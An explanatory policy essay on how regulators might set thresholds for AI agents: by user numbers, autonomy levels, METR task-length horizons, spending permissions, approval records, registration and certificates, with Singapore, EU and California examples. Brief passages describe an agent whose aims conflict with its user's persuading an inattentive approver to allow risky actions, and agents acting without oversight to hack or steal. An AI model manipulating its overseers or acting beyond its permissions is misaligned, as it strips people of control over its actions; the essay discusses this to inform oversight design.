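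The danger of a popular service also depends on who its users are. A companion chatbot with 500,000 lonely teenage users may need closer oversight than a recipe assistant with 50 million adult users, but only the recipe assistant would pass the thresholds in the DSA or H.R. 8094. A legislator could set a lower threshold for services that attract many children. The company would then have to estimate its users' ages, and either collect more personal data or accept a rougher count.

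## Levels of autonomy as a threshold

A chatbot can draft an email for someone to check. With access to that person's account, the same model can also send it. The second system has more autonomy, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines as the extent to which a system is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The paper is about agents, which are systems that use AI models to take actions such as clicking a button or running code. Giving the model permission to send the email doesn't change its test results or its number of users, and the customer may not have to pay for that permission.

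Autonomy is also different from access to tools. An agent that runs a calculator all day without supervision is highly autonomous but can do little harm. Another agent might have access to a company's bank account but need permission for every payment. A threshold based only on autonomy would cover the first agent and miss the second, so a regulator would have to consider both autonomy and access to tools.

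### Two scales of autonomy

Engineers were grading automation long before AI agents existed. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale for controlling undersea equipment remotely. It also cites the driving levels published by the standards body SAE as proof that a scale can anchor regulation:

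| SAE level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road constantly |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and stops safely if it can't continue | Nothing, in those conditions |
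| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

The most important legal step is from Level 2 to Level 3, where the driver may stop watching the road. California's driverless taxi permits similarly depend on whether a safety driver is in the car. But a higher level doesn't necessarily mean more danger. A Level 4 shuttle that never leaves a campus may be safer than a Level 2 car on a highway.

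Feng and colleagues base their five levels for AI agents on the user's role. Suppose a dental clinic uses an agent to buy gloves, with the same model at every level:

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the clinic newly permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Suggests suppliers when the manager asks | Reading catalogs |
| 2, collaborator | Compares prices and fills a basket, which the manager can edit or take over | Working on its own part of the task |
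| 3, consultant | Runs the whole purchase but asks the manager about brands and budget | Planning the purchase and contacting suppliers |
| 4, approver | Chooses and orders the gloves, and asks only about orders above $500 | Spending up to $500 an order without asking |
| 5, observer | Orders and pays for everything | Spending without any approval |

At Level 5, the manager can read the agent's log or shut the agent off, but can't correct it. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, though they see a better case for agents confined to a simulation.

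The names of the levels can cause confusion. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, includes another scale on which the AI is a "consultant" at Level 2 and a "collaborator" at Level 3. Feng and colleagues use these words for the user, and in the opposite order. A law that required an audit of "Level 3 agents" would have to specify which scale applies.

### The length of tasks

METR publishes the best-known figures on autonomous work and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It collects more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt most of them. Each AI agent tries each task six times. METR then fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

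A model with a two-hour horizon may have much more or less than a 50% chance of success on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The longest horizons are the hardest to measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and it had only guesses at how long many of them would take people. It warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

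METR's update of November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer tasks. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, so a fixed threshold would soon go out of date, just as a training compute threshold would.

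Suppose a law set the threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ from each other, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A developer whose model measured 40 hours could argue that the true figure was 17, while a critic could argue for 92. The error matters less for predicting when leading models will pass the threshold, because a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress at the current rate.

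Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon also don't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. A model can therefore go from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

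Success on METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong reports that Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own work and none met its standard for an employee. The commentator Ramez Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that, at an 80% success rate, the task lengths estimated from METR's chart are 33 times the length of the tasks OpenAI's models can do in the company's own research.

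Even a perfect measurement of task length would not measure autonomy. A time horizon describes how difficult a task an agent can complete, and METR says it is not the length of time the agent can act by itself. The clinic's agent would therefore have the same horizon at all five levels. Task length belongs with the capability thresholds, and a regulator who wants to know what an agent may do without asking has to look at its permissions.

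### Permissions, spending and approvals

Permissions are easier to check than task length because the customer can usually see them in the agent's settings. A regulator could ask whether an agent can send messages, change files, run code or make payments, and which of these it can do without approval.

A spending limit is the most precise of these permissions, but it needs careful wording. If the clinic's agent can spend $500 an order without asking and places 100 orders a day, it can spend $50,000 a day. A daily or monthly cap would prevent this. The agent might also commit the clinic to a three-year supply contract with nothing due at signing, so the limit should also cover future payments the agent commits to.

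Counting how often a person approves an agent's actions can overstate oversight, because people get tired. If an agent sends 300 requests a day, a manager who gives each one a minute needs five hours. A manager who gives each one four seconds needs only 20 minutes, and the records still show that a human approved everything. Feng and colleagues warn of this "rubber stamping". They add that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

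A better measure would be how many bad requests the person catches. The clinic could occasionally plant one, such as an order for a thousand times more gloves than it needs, and see whether the manager rejects it. Airports test their security screeners the same way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags.

Feng and colleagues propose a different test, in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it performs too poorly, a person gives it approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it succeeds. The agent's autonomy level depends on how much help it needed. This would work for an agent that stops and waits for approval, but it could misclassify an incompetent agent. A purchasing agent with no spending limit that kept buying the wrong gloves would fail the first round and get a lower level, even though the clinic would have more reason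 to worry about it.

### Laws and guidance on autonomy

Singapore has the most detailed government guidance on agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which a minister launched at Davos on January 22, 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents from third parties.

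According to Mondaq, the framework recommends giving each agent an identity tied to a supervising agent or user, and deciding in advance which actions need human approval. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has been reliable. IMDA updated the framework on May 20. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* reports that the new version covers agents in warehouses and delivery networks, and advises organizations to assess each use by its autonomy, its complexity, and the data and outside systems the agent can reach.

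The framework sets no threshold at which a new duty begins. That is reasonable for voluntary advice, since a company can use its own judgment, but a law with fines would need a clearer test.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems that is proportionate to their risks, autonomy and context. A system is high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring, so autonomy affects how much oversight it needs but doesn't trigger the requirement. The Commission may also consider a model's autonomy and tools when deciding whether to place it in the upper tier of general-purpose models.

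Privacy law offers a closer example of an autonomy trigger. Rules that California's privacy agency adopted in 2025 give people rights when a business uses software to make significant decisions about them, such as whether to hire them, without human involvement. To avoid the rules, the business must have a reviewer who knows how to interpret the software's output, actually analyzes it, and has the authority to change the decision. This test suits decisions about one applicant at a time, but a reviewer wouldn't have time to do this for an agent that takes thousands of small actions an hour.

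California's frontier law, SB 53, mentions autonomy only in its definition of catastrophic risk. One of the listed causes is a model that acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition determines which dangers large developers must address in their safety frameworks. Releasing a more autonomous agent doesn't itself create a duty, and the risk counts as catastrophic only if the potential harm reaches the law's thresholds for deaths or damage.

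The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act came closer to an autonomy trigger. It would have required developers to report when a frontier model autonomously did something its user hadn't requested, if the behavior was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The legislature later dropped this clause.

### Registering agents

If a clinic's AI agent orders gloves and the clinic refuses to pay, the supplier needs to know whom to sue. In mid-2025 this was seldom a problem, because users of shopping agents had to enter their own names and card details for each purchase. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) expects identifying who is responsible to become urgent as agents trade for days without supervision. She proposes a public register that would link each agent to an accountable person or company, much as companies already register an address for legal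 papers.

Suppliers and other trading partners would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it. An official could then stop the agent from doing business legally by revoking its registration, even if its owner refused to turn it off. Hadfield also thinks that agents may eventually need to be able to own property and be sued in their own names, as companies can.

This trigger would apply when an agent enters a market to trade, so no one would have to measure its autonomy or find out whether its developer had charged for it. It would help a supplier left with an unpaid bill. But it would do little against an agent that breaks into a computer, because the victim never agrees to deal with the agent and has no chance to check the register.

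### Responsibility for permissions

A carmaker largely fixes a car's SAE level when it builds the car, but a business that buys an AI agent can often raise the agent's autonomy with a few clicks, months after the sale. An audit of the clinic's agent at Level 3 would be of little use in judging the same agent after the manager had given it a payment card and turned off approvals.

Feng and colleagues try to solve this with autonomy certificates. A developer would submit its agent to an outside body, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, with evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The certificate would cover one set of tools and one environment, and the developer would have to renew it if either changed. Renewal could be quick for minor changes, but a developer with thousands of customers can't apply again each time one of them connects a new tool. A more practical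 certificate would cover a range of settings, and the software would block anything outside it.

A legislator could then divide the duties by who controls what. The developer decides which settings exist, which apply by default, and whether the agent follows them. If the clinic sets a limit of $500 and the agent spends $5,000, the developer should have to explain why. The clinic sets the limit and chooses who checks the requests. If it raises the limit to $50,000 and nobody reads the log, most of the responsibility should move to the clinic.

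This division assumes that customers understand their choices. Under Singapore's framework, users should learn what an agent can do, what data it can access and what they themselves are responsible for, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. A hospital chain can act on that information, but a retiree who lets an agent manage her savings may not be able to. For consumer products, developers should take on more of the responsibility, for example by setting low default spending limits and making people confirm any increase.

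The framework also recommends that companies allocate responsibilities by contract. A contract can help a clinic and its software supplier decide who pays, but it can't take away the rights of an outsider whom the agent harms. A legislator would still have to decide whom the outsider can sue.

A developer that uses its own agents internally, as in several of the 2026 incidents, is both developer and customer. A duty to approve and record an agent's permissions could begin when the developer first grants them, before there is an outside customer to share the responsibility.
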